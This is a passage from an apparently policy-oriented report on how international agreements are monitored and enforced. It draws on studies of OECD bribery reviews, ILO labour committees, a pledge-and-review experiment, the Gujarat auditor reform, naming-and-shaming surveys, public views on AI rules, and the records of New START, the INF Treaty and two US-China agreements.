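Jensen and Malesky did not expect bribery to rise among firms from outside the convention. They suggest that bribery was growing throughout Vietnam's economy after the country joined the World Trade Organization, and that signatories' firms would have followed the same trend without Phase 3. But if stricter review caused the rise among outside firms, those firms are a poor comparison group.

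Jensen and Malesky developed this second explanation with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford. *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, from the Duke Center for International Development, summarises their model. Firms choose whether to stay out of a market, enter honestly, or pay a bribe, which costs more but guarantees access. Each additional entrant reduces the others' profits. When a treaty makes bribery riskier for some firms, fewer of them enter, and the potential profits rise for firms that the treaty does not cover. Some of those firms then find a bribe worth paying. This shift of forbidden conduct to actors outside an agreement is called leakage.

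They tested related predictions with survey data from Vietnam. After Phase 3 began, countries that enforced the convention accounted for a smaller share of new firms and capital. Firms from these countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses. Part of the fall in bribery may therefore have come from firms staying away, and some of it may have been concealment.

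How much the agreement achieved depends heavily on what caused the rise among non-signatories' firms. The next table applies both explanations to the raw and adjusted changes, assuming that signatories' firms make up 59% of foreign investors throughout.

| Figures and explanation | Effect on signatories' firms (points) | Effect on other firms (points) | Effect on all foreign firms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
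| Raw figures, bribery was rising everywhere | −14 | 0 | −8 |
| Raw figures, Phase 3 caused the rise | −8 | +6 | −2 |
| Adjusted figures, bribery was rising everywhere | −19 | 0 | −11 |
| Adjusted figures, Phase 3 caused the rise | −5 | +14 | +3 |

The Duke summary says the increase among non-members' firms was large enough to offset the reduction. This is true of the adjusted figures if leakage explains the whole increase, but not of the raw figures. Both causes may have contributed, in which case the true effect lies in between.

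### A worldwide test

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, looked for the same pattern in 195 countries and territories from 2000 to 2019. They collected 1,445 cases of alleged cross-border bribery but used only the 658 that first came to light outside the firm's home country, because closer investigation at home could inflate the count. Most of the 658 came to light in the United States or in the country where the firm allegedly paid the bribe.

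Before Phase 3, the firms of a typical participating country were involved in 0.74 such cases a year. Six years after a country entered Phase 3, its firms had about one case a year fewer relative to firms from other countries. The gap grew slowly and became consistently statistically significant only after the fourth year. A country with 0.74 cases a year cannot reduce them by a whole case, so part of the gap probably comes from a change among the other firms.

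To separate compliance from leakage, Crippa and colleagues estimated how strongly firms from Phase 3 countries competed with firms from other countries in each foreign market. They analyzed pairs of countries, one where a firm was based and one where it operated. Pairs outside Phase 3 had about 7 cases a year per 10,000. Relative to the comparison group, Phase 3 reduced cases by about 7 per 10,000 pairs where competition with firms from other countries was weakest, 10 where it was medium and 20 where it was strongest.

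Crippa and colleagues treat the first figure as pure compliance, because firms that do not compete have little reason to react to each other. If compliance is the same in every market, the remainder is leakage, which comes to 3 cases per 10,000 pairs at medium competition and 13 at high competition. In the most competitive markets, leakage would then add almost twice as much bribery as the convention prevented.

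That last step is uncertain because firms may have paid more bribes in competitive markets to begin with, and so had more to cut. If Phase 3 reduced covered firms' cases in those markets by 14 instead of 7, leakage would account for only 6 of the 20.

The choice of cases could also exaggerate compliance. Prosecutors in signatory countries became more active around the time of Phase 3, with 641 cases from 2010 to 2014, up from 259 in the previous five years. If they began to act on cases before foreign authorities did, the count would omit those cases even though the firms had paid bribes. Still, the worldwide data make it less likely that Vietnam was an isolated case, and they support the view that restricting some competitors can shift the forbidden conduct to others.

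### What changed with Phase 3

Crippa and colleagues found no similar effect when they repeated their analysis with the dates of Phase 2. Phase 2 also included country visits, usually about a week long, so a visit alone was probably not enough to produce the effect. In the newer reviews, reviewers asked about specific allegations and how the authorities had handled them, so a firm had more reason to expect that a bribe would appear in a public report or lead to an investigation.

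Phase 1 is the closest this agreement came to an early joint review, because it started at about the time the convention entered into force. It dealt only with the wording of laws, and Jensen and Malesky did not expect it to affect firms. They also had too few firms from before 1997 to test for an effect. The clearest change in conduct came with a review that began eleven years after entry into force.

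The early review is still useful, because prosecutors need a law before they can enforce it, and the reviewers normally hold a state back from the next phase until it has acted on enough of their earlier recommendations. An early review that finds missing laws or staff could therefore make a later review of enforcement possible. But governments that stopped after the first review would have checked only what each party had put on paper.

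The OECD's working group on bribery, which conducts the reviews, meets four times a year. Delegates report on investigations in their countries, and others may ask why a government has not pursued a particular allegation or answered a request for legal help. In a 2015 survey of participants, 90% of the national delegates who answered said they felt pressure to carry out the group's recommendations. The pressure can build over several years, because a state has to keep reporting even when it is not under review.

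If a government makes too little progress, the group can evaluate it again in the same way. This takes a lot of time in several ministries, and delegates try hard to avoid it. The group can also write to a minister, send a delegation or issue a critical statement to the press. It once threatened to blacklist British companies, and Britain later passed a new Bribery Act, although a bribery scandal had also put pressure on the government.

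Delegates cannot always pass this pressure on. Officials in other ministries may hardly know the group exists, and a bad report may attract little attention where voters do not see foreign bribery as their problem. In the survey, 76% of participants thought the group put strong pressure on states, but only 51% thought it created strong public pressure. Around 2020, 21 of the 44 parties had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Some lacked investigators and money, but governments set investigators' budgets, so it is hard to separate a lack of capacity from a lack of political will.

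The survey records what participants believe, and about 60% of those invited did not reply. It helps explain how peer review might work, but the firm data are better evidence that peer review changed conduct.

### Who supplies the information

Peer reviewers and outside experts may both depend on what a government tells them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions are represented, makes it possible to compare reports based on what governments say with reports that also use information from others. It has two conventions on workers' rights to form unions and bargain collectively, and two of its committees monitor those rights.

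The Committee of Experts consists of 20 jurists. Every three years, governments that have ratified a fundamental convention describe the steps they have taken in law and in practice, and the committee publishes comments on governments that fall short. Unions and employers have only a limited chance to contribute. The Committee on Freedom of Association acts on complaints. A union or an employers' organisation can file one without its government's approval, even if the government has not ratified either convention. The committee then asks the government to respond, requests documents, and reports on the case, often for several years.

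*International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma, 2025) compared the effects of the two committees in 177 countries from 1985 to 2012. It measured labor rights with an index of 37 criteria, 21 for workers' legal protections and 16 for what happened in practice. A country that repealed a ban on unions could improve its legal score, but its practice score would not improve if employers continued to dismiss union members.

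During this period, 23 countries ratified both conventions and became subject to regular reporting by the Committee of Experts. Compared with similar countries that had not ratified, their laws improved for the first few years, but their practice did not clearly change. Laws and practice both improved a year after reports by the Committee on Freedom of Association.

Ma's explanation is that an expert can judge a labour code by reading it, but needs unions and other witnesses to find out how officials apply it. In one case, unions complained that China had arrested labour activists, and the government replied that it had made the arrests for other reasons. The committee then asked for the court records and obtained some. Without the complaint, it might not have known to ask for them. People who bring false complaints also risk losing credibility, and the committee closed fewer than 5% of complaints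 for lack of evidence.

This account is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Ma estimated the two effects with different methods, using ratification for one and the number of new reports for the other, and did not directly test whether the effects differed. Ratification also brings a legal obligation as well as reporting, so the new laws may have come from that obligation and not from the committee's comments.

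Another difficulty is that unions tend to file complaints when conditions are unusually bad. Suppose a government normally commits five serious violations a year but commits ten during a wave of strikes. Unions complain, the committee reports, and the next year the government returns to five. The report would appear to have halved the violations even if it had no effect. The delay between a complaint and the first report reduces this problem, but many disputes last for years. The index's measure of conduct is also not fully independent of the monitor, because it draws on the ILO's own reports as well as those of the US State Department and an international union organisation.

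The make-up of the two committees also matters for designing a non-party agency. The Committee of Experts consists of independent jurists. The Committee on Freedom of Association has an independent chair and representatives of governments, employers and workers, yet only its reports were associated with better practice. If Ma is right, a monitor's independence may matter less than whether people who know about violations can report them to it.

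Monitors can also combine scheduled self-reports with information from outsiders. Under the Convention Against Torture, governments report on themselves to a committee of independent experts. NGOs can send the committee their own accounts, which its members use to question government officials. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons found that reporting was associated with less torture and inhumane treatment, and they traced its influence through NGO reports, media coverage and debates in national legislatures. This is more encouraging than Ma's result for self-reporting, but the two findings are compatible if the outside accounts produce much of the effect. The association may also arise because governments that take part seriously already want to reduce torture.

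### Inspectors, rewards and volunteers

These committees could offer governments little in return for better conduct, but the 1999 textile agreement between the United States and Cambodia offered larger import quotas. The United States limited its imports of Cambodian clothing but agreed to raise the quotas if working conditions in the industry substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international standards. The ILO, which was not a party to the agreement, inspected the factories and reported its findings. The American government then decided how much to raise the quotas.

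The reward depended on conditions across the industry, so a factory that treated its workers badly could still benefit from improvements made by others. Suppose 200 equal factories share a quota increase worth $20 million, and each would have to spend $50,000 to comply. The increase is worth $100,000 to each factory, so they are better off if all of them comply. But if one factory's conduct will hardly affect the American decision, its owner can save $50,000 by doing nothing. Public reports on named factories reduce this problem because buyers can avoid the worst ones. A government can also make each factory's right to export depend on admitting the inspectors.

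The quotas ended at the start of 2005, along with the worldwide system of textile quotas, but the ILO continued its inspections. In 2006 it stopped publicly naming factories that broke the rules, and it began again in 2014. Working conditions should have worsened after 2004 if they depended mainly on the quota reward, or after 2006, with a recovery after 2014, if publicity mattered more. The comparison is difficult because the loss of quotas also exposed Cambodian factories to much stronger foreign competition, which could itself have affected conditions. The American decisions to raise quotas are also a poor measure of compliance, because they were partly political.

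The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluations, which began in 2016, use outside experts without any such reward. A government invites a team to examine how well the country can prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The team and national officials agree on scores from 1 to 5 for areas such as laboratories and surveillance, and the results are normally public. The process has some features of an early joint review, because the two sides look for gaps together and nobody has to make an accusation.

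But a high score means that a country can detect an outbreak, and its government may still conceal one. The evaluations are also voluntary, so the selection effect makes it hard to learn what they achieved by comparing countries that invited the experts with countries that did not.

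## Controlled experiments on review and auditing

Experiments avoid the selection effect by assigning reviews at random. Researchers cannot do this with treaties between states, but they have randomly assigned peer review to groups of students, auditors to factories, and news of foreign criticism to voters.

### A climate game with grades

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested peer review with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They wanted to know whether the review process in the Paris Agreement would change what countries contribute or only what they promise. The students played in groups of five, and each received 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 chips worth €1, which they could keep or contribute to a common pool. Each chip in the pool paid every member of the group €0.05.

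The group also faced a possible disaster that would cost each player €20. The disaster was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, and each chip above 50 cut its probability by two percentage points. A player who contributed a €1 chip beyond the first 50 got back only €0.45 on average (€0.05 plus 2% of €20), while the five players together got €2.25. Each player therefore did best by contributing nothing, even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

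Each group first chose a target. Each player then pledged an amount, and the group contributed in two rounds. Targets and pledges were not binding, and players saw each other's choices after each stage. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do, and saw the average grades. The grades did not affect payments.

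| Version | Average grade from other players | Lowest and highest group contribution (chips) | Average contribution compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | | 35 to 78 | |
| Review after the pledges | 2.1 | 54 to 85 | No significant difference |
| Review between the two rounds | 3.3 | 30 to 92 | No significant difference |
| Review after the second round | 3.6 | 25 to 95 | 19% higher (p = 0.112) |

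Review raised the group targets that players proposed. The average proposal was 79 chips without review and about 13 chips higher when players expected a review straight after the pledges or at the end of the game. Pledges also rose, although the evidence for this was weaker.

The effect on contributions is much less certain. The largest increase, 19%, narrowly missed statistical significance even at the 10% level. If the increase was real, it cut the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%. With only nine or ten groups playing each version, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so it does not show that review leaves contributions unchanged.

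Barrett and Dannenberg think that review worked indirectly. In their data, groups with higher targets made higher pledges, and players contributed more if they had pledged more or expected more from the others. But the researchers randomised only the review. Generous people may both pledge more and expect more of others, so the later steps in this chain may not be causal.

The players also knew exactly what everyone had contributed, so review added judgement but no information. The game therefore tests social pressure rather than detection. Earlier experiments had also found that people respond to approval and disapproval even when these carry no direct cost.

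### Early grades reward promises

Players gave better grades when the review came earlier. When they had only pledges to judge, they gave better grades to those who pledged more. After the first round, grades depended on contributions, not pledges. At the end of the game, a player who had pledged more received a worse grade for the same contribution, because high pledges had often not been kept.

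An early joint review that can examine only plans may likewise favour the party with the most impressive plans. The version of the game with a review between the two rounds is closest to an early joint review, because players had begun to act and could still change course. That review had no clear effect on contributions, though only nine groups played this version.

Players also rated their own conduct about one grade better than other players rated it. This is a minor reason for caution about self-reporting, because the gap appeared even though players had the same facts about themselves as about everyone else, and their grades were private, so they had no reason to use them to impress anyone.

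A few uncooperative players seemed to do a lot of damage. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The eleven most successful groups had one such player in total. When some players gave little, others tended to cut their contributions in the second round. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that a review process should be combined with other measures. Bad grades carried no penalty, so the game cannot show how much more effective review would be if they did.

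A later laboratory test, based on a bargaining model inspired by the Paris Agreement, had more encouraging results. Pledge and review improved efficiency in every setting, including one where theory predicted no benefit. It may have helped because it gave players who would cooperate if others did a risk-free way to test their partners.

### Who hires the auditor

The reviewers in these games could see everything, but governments often depend on reports from people who may have reasons to lie. In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which created a conflict of interest that can also arise when AI developers pay their evaluators. An auditor with a reputation for strict reports could expect to lose business. Factories reported paying about $480 for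 an audit, but proper sampling and analysis would have cost about $800 for a typical textile plant. Auditors had therefore probably not taken some of the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, for two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes:

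- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which was enough to cover the sampling and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
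- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning those plants' auditors. The table gives approximate shares calculated from the published estimates for this period.

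| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, many reported readings fell just below the limit, which made plants look compliant without attracting attention. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

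The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, the figures imply that they disclosed about 35% of violations under the old system and 86% under the new one. This would raise p in the detection model from 0.35 to 0.86 without any new technology.

The new system improved reporting without requiring more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that, within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. How the parties to an agreement select, pay and check monitors may therefore matter as much as which organisation they choose.

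This is the strongest evidence on who should choose and pay a monitor, but the researchers tested the four changes together, and the changes probably depend on each other. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can still invent readings. Back-checks are less effective if plants can still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work.

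Some non-experimental evidence is available on the separate changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and only at plants under the new system. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. A government could not predict from either result what would happen if it adopted central payment alone.

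### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were genuine.

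The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by up to half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed plants' conduct mainly where a serious penalty was likely, much as bribery fell only among firms whose home countries enforced the OECD convention.

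The experiment also shows that compliance figures can mislead. Looking only at how many readings met the limit would have missed most of the reduction in pollution. The auditors' own reports would have been even more misleading, because they showed compliance 18 points lower at the plants under the new system, although those plants were cleaner.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but the calculation relies on several strong assumptions. Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. The colleges that carried out the back-checks could eventually collude with the auditors, in which case the colleges would need monitoring too.

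### Foreign criticism and public opinion

Dai proposed that a monitor with no power to punish might still influence a government by informing its voters. Tingley and Tomz (2022) tested a version of this idea in four survey experiments with American adults, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*.

The 2,884 participants in the first experiment read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Each participant then read one of three randomly chosen outcomes: the government passed no new laws, passed laws that would cut emissions by 5%, or passed laws that would achieve the full 25%. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table shows how many approved of what the government had done.

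| Government's action | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| 5% cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25% cut | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had partly complied. Tingley and Tomz expected this, because people who already disapprove of inaction learn little from hearing foreigners condemn it, but people are more open to persuasion when a government has partly kept its promise. If other countries criticise only broken promises, a government that moves from partial to full compliance gains about 30 points of approval instead of 9.

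The same figures show that criticism also reduces the approval that governments unable or unwilling to comply fully can gain from a small cut. Without criticism, a 5% cut earns 47 points more approval than doing nothing, but it earns only 26 points more if other countries criticise both responses. Reviewers who condemn every shortfall may therefore encourage governments that are close to compliance while giving others less reason to take a first step.

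Governments can also soften the effect by answering their critics. In the second experiment, the government admitted that the other countries were right, apologised and promised to do more. Criticism then reduced approval of the 5% cut by 8 points instead of 22. In the third experiment, the government told other countries not to meddle, and criticism still reduced approval by 16 points. An apology is easy to offer at a joint review, but the experiment did not test how voters would react if the government failed to improve afterwards.

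In the fourth experiment, criticism lowered approval of the 5% cut by 13 to 19 points, and it made little difference whether the critics were allies, other countries or both. None of the critics was an international organisation or a neutral inspector, so the experiment did not test whether voters would find a non-party agency more convincing than a rival government.

Participants also had no reason to doubt the accusation, because they had already read in the scenario what the government had done. Outside a survey, people might never hear the criticism or might believe their government's denial. Tingley and Tomz acknowledge that their results show only how people could react if they learned of the criticism. They also measured approval of a policy rather than votes. All their participants were American, so the results may not apply to countries without competitive elections.

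An international commitment may influence opinion even before anyone reviews it. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) found, in earlier American survey experiments, much more support for emission controls in scenarios where the country had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the agreement's targets were voluntary. Stronger penalties are likely to be more divisive. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, trade measures linked to climate performance seemed most legitimate in rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe. Other countries were more likely to see them as a risk to cooperation.

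### Public support for international rules on AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. The survey took place in December 2025 and covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

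Putting safety first had the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI.

Preferences varied by country in a way that matters for any agreement between the leading AI powers. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two countries that dominate AI are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive position.

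The proposals did not mention inspections, reports or penalties. Some people who favour international rules might object to foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres, while some sceptics of the rules might come to support them if a trusted body could check the rival country. An experiment could test this by varying who inspects, what they may see and whether the rival accepts the same terms.

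### Stakes, secrecy and power

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that peer pressure can lead people to promise more, that auditors respond to how they are selected, paid and checked, and that criticism can turn voters against partial compliance. It is much harder to infer how large these effects would be among rival governments.

One reason is that the temptations were small compared with a decisive military lead. A student who contributed nothing kept chips worth €15.50, and a factory saved the cost of cleaning its wastewater.

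The violations were also easy to find. Gujarat's auditors knew where each factory released its smoke and wastewater, but they did not report what they could have measured there. Better incentives should help when inspectors do not report violations, but they cannot reveal a laboratory that nobody outside the government knows about.

The regulator in Gujarat also had powers that no treaty body has over a major state. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at about 10% of the plants. It could impose a new auditor on a plant without the plant's consent, whereas states have to agree to inspection and can usually withdraw later. If each state could reject individual inspectors, it could hold out for lenient ones, much as the plants had done under the old system. Random assignment would work between states only if they gave up the right to reject inspectors in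 advance.

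## Case records: nuclear, chemical and trade agreements

Governments, unlike the factories in Gujarat, can turn inspectors away, and several have. The records of individual agreements show how rival governments with a lot at stake treat their monitors, and how the other parties respond when they discover a violation.

An agreement can fail in two ways after one party cheats. The other parties may not detect the violation in time to act, or they may detect it but have no response that restores compliance or makes up for the damage. More inspectors can help with detection, but they do little when the parties already know about a violation but can't agree on a response or have nothing left to threaten.

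### New START

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force on 5 February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries monitored each other, with no role for an outside body. Each could inspect the other 18 times a year, watch it by satellite and receive data on its forces every six months. A joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

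The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how inspectors checked warheads. The host declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Each side could check up to ten missiles a year in this way. Such a small sample is much more likely to detect large-scale cheating than minor cheating. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would find at least one 65% of the time. If one in fifty did, the probability would be 18%.

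New START's inspections and joint commission worked for about a decade. By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and held 19 meetings of the commission, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in a law journal. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, reviewed American findings since 1984 and reported that the United States had consistently judged Russia to be complying with New START. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the two countries resolved their disputes under the earlier START treaty through diplomacy and a similar commission.

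The breakdown began in March 2020, when both sides chose to pause inspections because of the pandemic. On 8 August 2022 the United States gave notice that it intended to resume inspections, and by the next day Russia had exempted all its sites from inspection. Russia relied on a clause that allows temporary exemptions, and complained that American travel and visa restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States replied that the clause covered only specific problems at specific sites. In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission four days before it was due to start, then refused to set a new date. The United States formally found Russia in violation in January 2023. The following month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the numerical limits.

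This violation was easy for the other side to detect, because inspectors know immediately when the host turns them away. The argument about the exemption clause was also over the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes expect discussion to resolve. But a commission with two members cannot meet if one stays away. Putin's main complaint was about Western support for Ukraine, which the commission had no power to settle. Similarly, China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

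The American response was mild and reversible. The United States stopped sending its six-monthly data in March 2023 and its routine notifications in June, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. These measures did not bring Russia back, which is unsurprising, since they withheld information that Russia had just decided it could do without.

### What the loss of inspections cost

In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. For 2024, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. That assessment relied on satellites and other national intelligence, according to *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty's expiry. Inspections would have reduced the uncertainty,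 though the State Department did not think they would have removed it.

A few extra warheads among 1,550 make little military difference, and the State Department did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American security. Suspicion may have done more harm. The first American finding concerned only inspections and meetings, but the chair of the House Armed Services Committee argued that the military should assume Russia had broken the warhead limits or would do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* criticises this argument for going beyond the evidence. In the detection model, this suspicion is a rise in false alarms (q). The loss of inspections caused it, even though satellites could still detect a large build-up.

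New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the longest extension its text allowed. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits informally for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials want a new agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to take part at this stage. Russia's foreign minister said that his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. In November 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but such a statement does not restore the treaty's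 limits, inspections or commission.

The Federation of American Scientists considers mutual inspections politically implausible for now and suggests that the countries could cooperate in monitoring each other by satellite. This could verify the number of launchers and bombers but would be much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile, which inspectors had been able to do.

### The INF Treaty

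The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, a category that began at 500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed about 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty's only remaining check was a joint commission. Either party could call a meeting of the commission at any time (Reif 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*), but it met in 2003 and then not again for 13 years (Arms Control Association, *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*).

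Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, and started flight tests in 2008. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* explains how Russia hid the purpose of the tests. The INF Treaty made an exception for some tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test might have looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

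American reports for 2010 to 2013 recorded no new problems with the treaty. The United States first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013, five years after the tests began, and accused it publicly in 2014. It is unclear how much of the delay was spent detecting the tests and how much was spent working out what they meant. Russia denied the accusation and later deployed several battalions. The commission finally met in November 2016 and again in December 2017, but made no progress. The United States withdrew in 2019, eleven years after the first test.

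Regular meetings of the commission between 2003 and 2016 would have given American officials an occasion to ask about odd-looking tests. But the lack of such meetings was only part of the problem, since Russia had no intention of explaining the tests.

Russia also no longer valued the treaty much, which would have limited what better monitoring could achieve. In 2005 its officials suggested to the United States that the two countries end the treaty together. Russia therefore had little to lose by cheating, because the penalty was American withdrawal, which freed it from a restriction it had wanted to escape. Still, Russia chose to cheat in secret instead of leaving openly, so it must have seen some disadvantage in being the one to end the treaty.

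For several years Russia complied with New START, which had inspections, while it violated the INF Treaty, which no longer had them. Inspections may not explain the difference, because Russia had other reasons to treat the two treaties differently, and inspectors who visited declared missile bases might never have seen a new missile at a test site.

### Two agreements between the United States and China

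The Phase One trade deal, signed on 15 January 2020, had stronger penalties than either nuclear treaty. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. In return, the United States halved its tariffs on $120 billion of Chinese imports and suspended others it had planned. *The U.S.-China “Phase One” Deal* (Bisio, Horne and colleagues, 2020) describes the dispute process. Officials at rising levels had 45 days to resolve a complaint. If they failed, the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier had to meet within 30 days of a request. The side that complained could then suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure.

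The 2020 U.S.-China trade agreement gave no tribunal or other outside body the power to settle disputes. The American negotiator, Robert Lighthizer, said, "The only arbitrator I trust is myself." According to *Why the 2020 U.S.-China Trade Agreement Needs Anticorruption Provisions* (Chow, 2021), the United States could declare China in breach and impose sanctions by itself. China was not allowed to retaliate and could only withdraw, in which case the old tariffs could return.

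China's purchases nevertheless fell short of its promise. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on whether one measures total purchases or only the promised increase. American exports of the products in the deal were worth about $134 billion in 2017. The full two-year target was about $468 billion, which is twice that amount plus the promised increase of about $200 billion. If China had kept buying at the 2017 rate, it would have reached 57% of the full target but delivered none of the increase.

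Trade statistics make a shortfall easy to detect, so an outside inspectorate would have added little. But the statistics would have looked much the same whether China was unable or unwilling to buy more, so a neutral body might have been more useful in deciding whether it had an excuse. The deal called for consultations if a natural disaster or other unforeseeable event caused a delay, and the coronavirus was already spreading when the deal took effect. The target was also extremely ambitious, requiring exports in 2021 to be 92% higher than in 2017.

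The deal's ban on forcing foreign firms to hand over technology had the opposite weakness. It set no measurable targets, and American firms were often reluctant to report such pressure because they feared a backlash from the Chinese government. Leaving trade monitoring to the victims, as Dai describes, works only if they are willing to complain. The deal also required China to produce an action plan on intellectual property within 30 days of signing, which was the closest it came to an early review. Like the first phase of the OECD's bribery reviews, the plan could show a government's intentions but not whether it would carry them out.

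The 2022 agreement on audit inspections had a much more demanding early test. More than 200 Chinese companies were listed in New York, but China treated their auditors' records as state secrets. American regulators had reached agreements with China in 2013 and 2016, and gave up on both after failing to get the information they wanted. In late 2020 Congress passed a law under which the companies would lose their American listings if China did not open the records within three years. The companies' share prices fell sharply from early 2021. In August 2022 the two governments announced a third agreement, and the American audit regulator set out to test it and decide by December whether it was working.

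Young was sceptical of the agreement in *China, U.S. Stock Regulators Hope New Agreement Will Succeed Where Others Haven’t*, written just after the announcement. The full terms were secret, and the two sides described them differently. The American regulator expected complete access to any firm it chose. China's regulator said the two sides would plan inspections together and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. A short trial is useful here because it would expose such a difference within months. However, one side would judge the results, so the arrangement was not strictly a joint review.

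The sequence suggests that the threat of delisting brought China back to negotiations after two agreements without such a threat had failed. The announcement by itself is evidence about bargaining, but it does not yet show compliance, because China could sign an agreement and still not give inspectors what they ask for.

### Outside inspectors

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. If its board believes that a state has broken the rules, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

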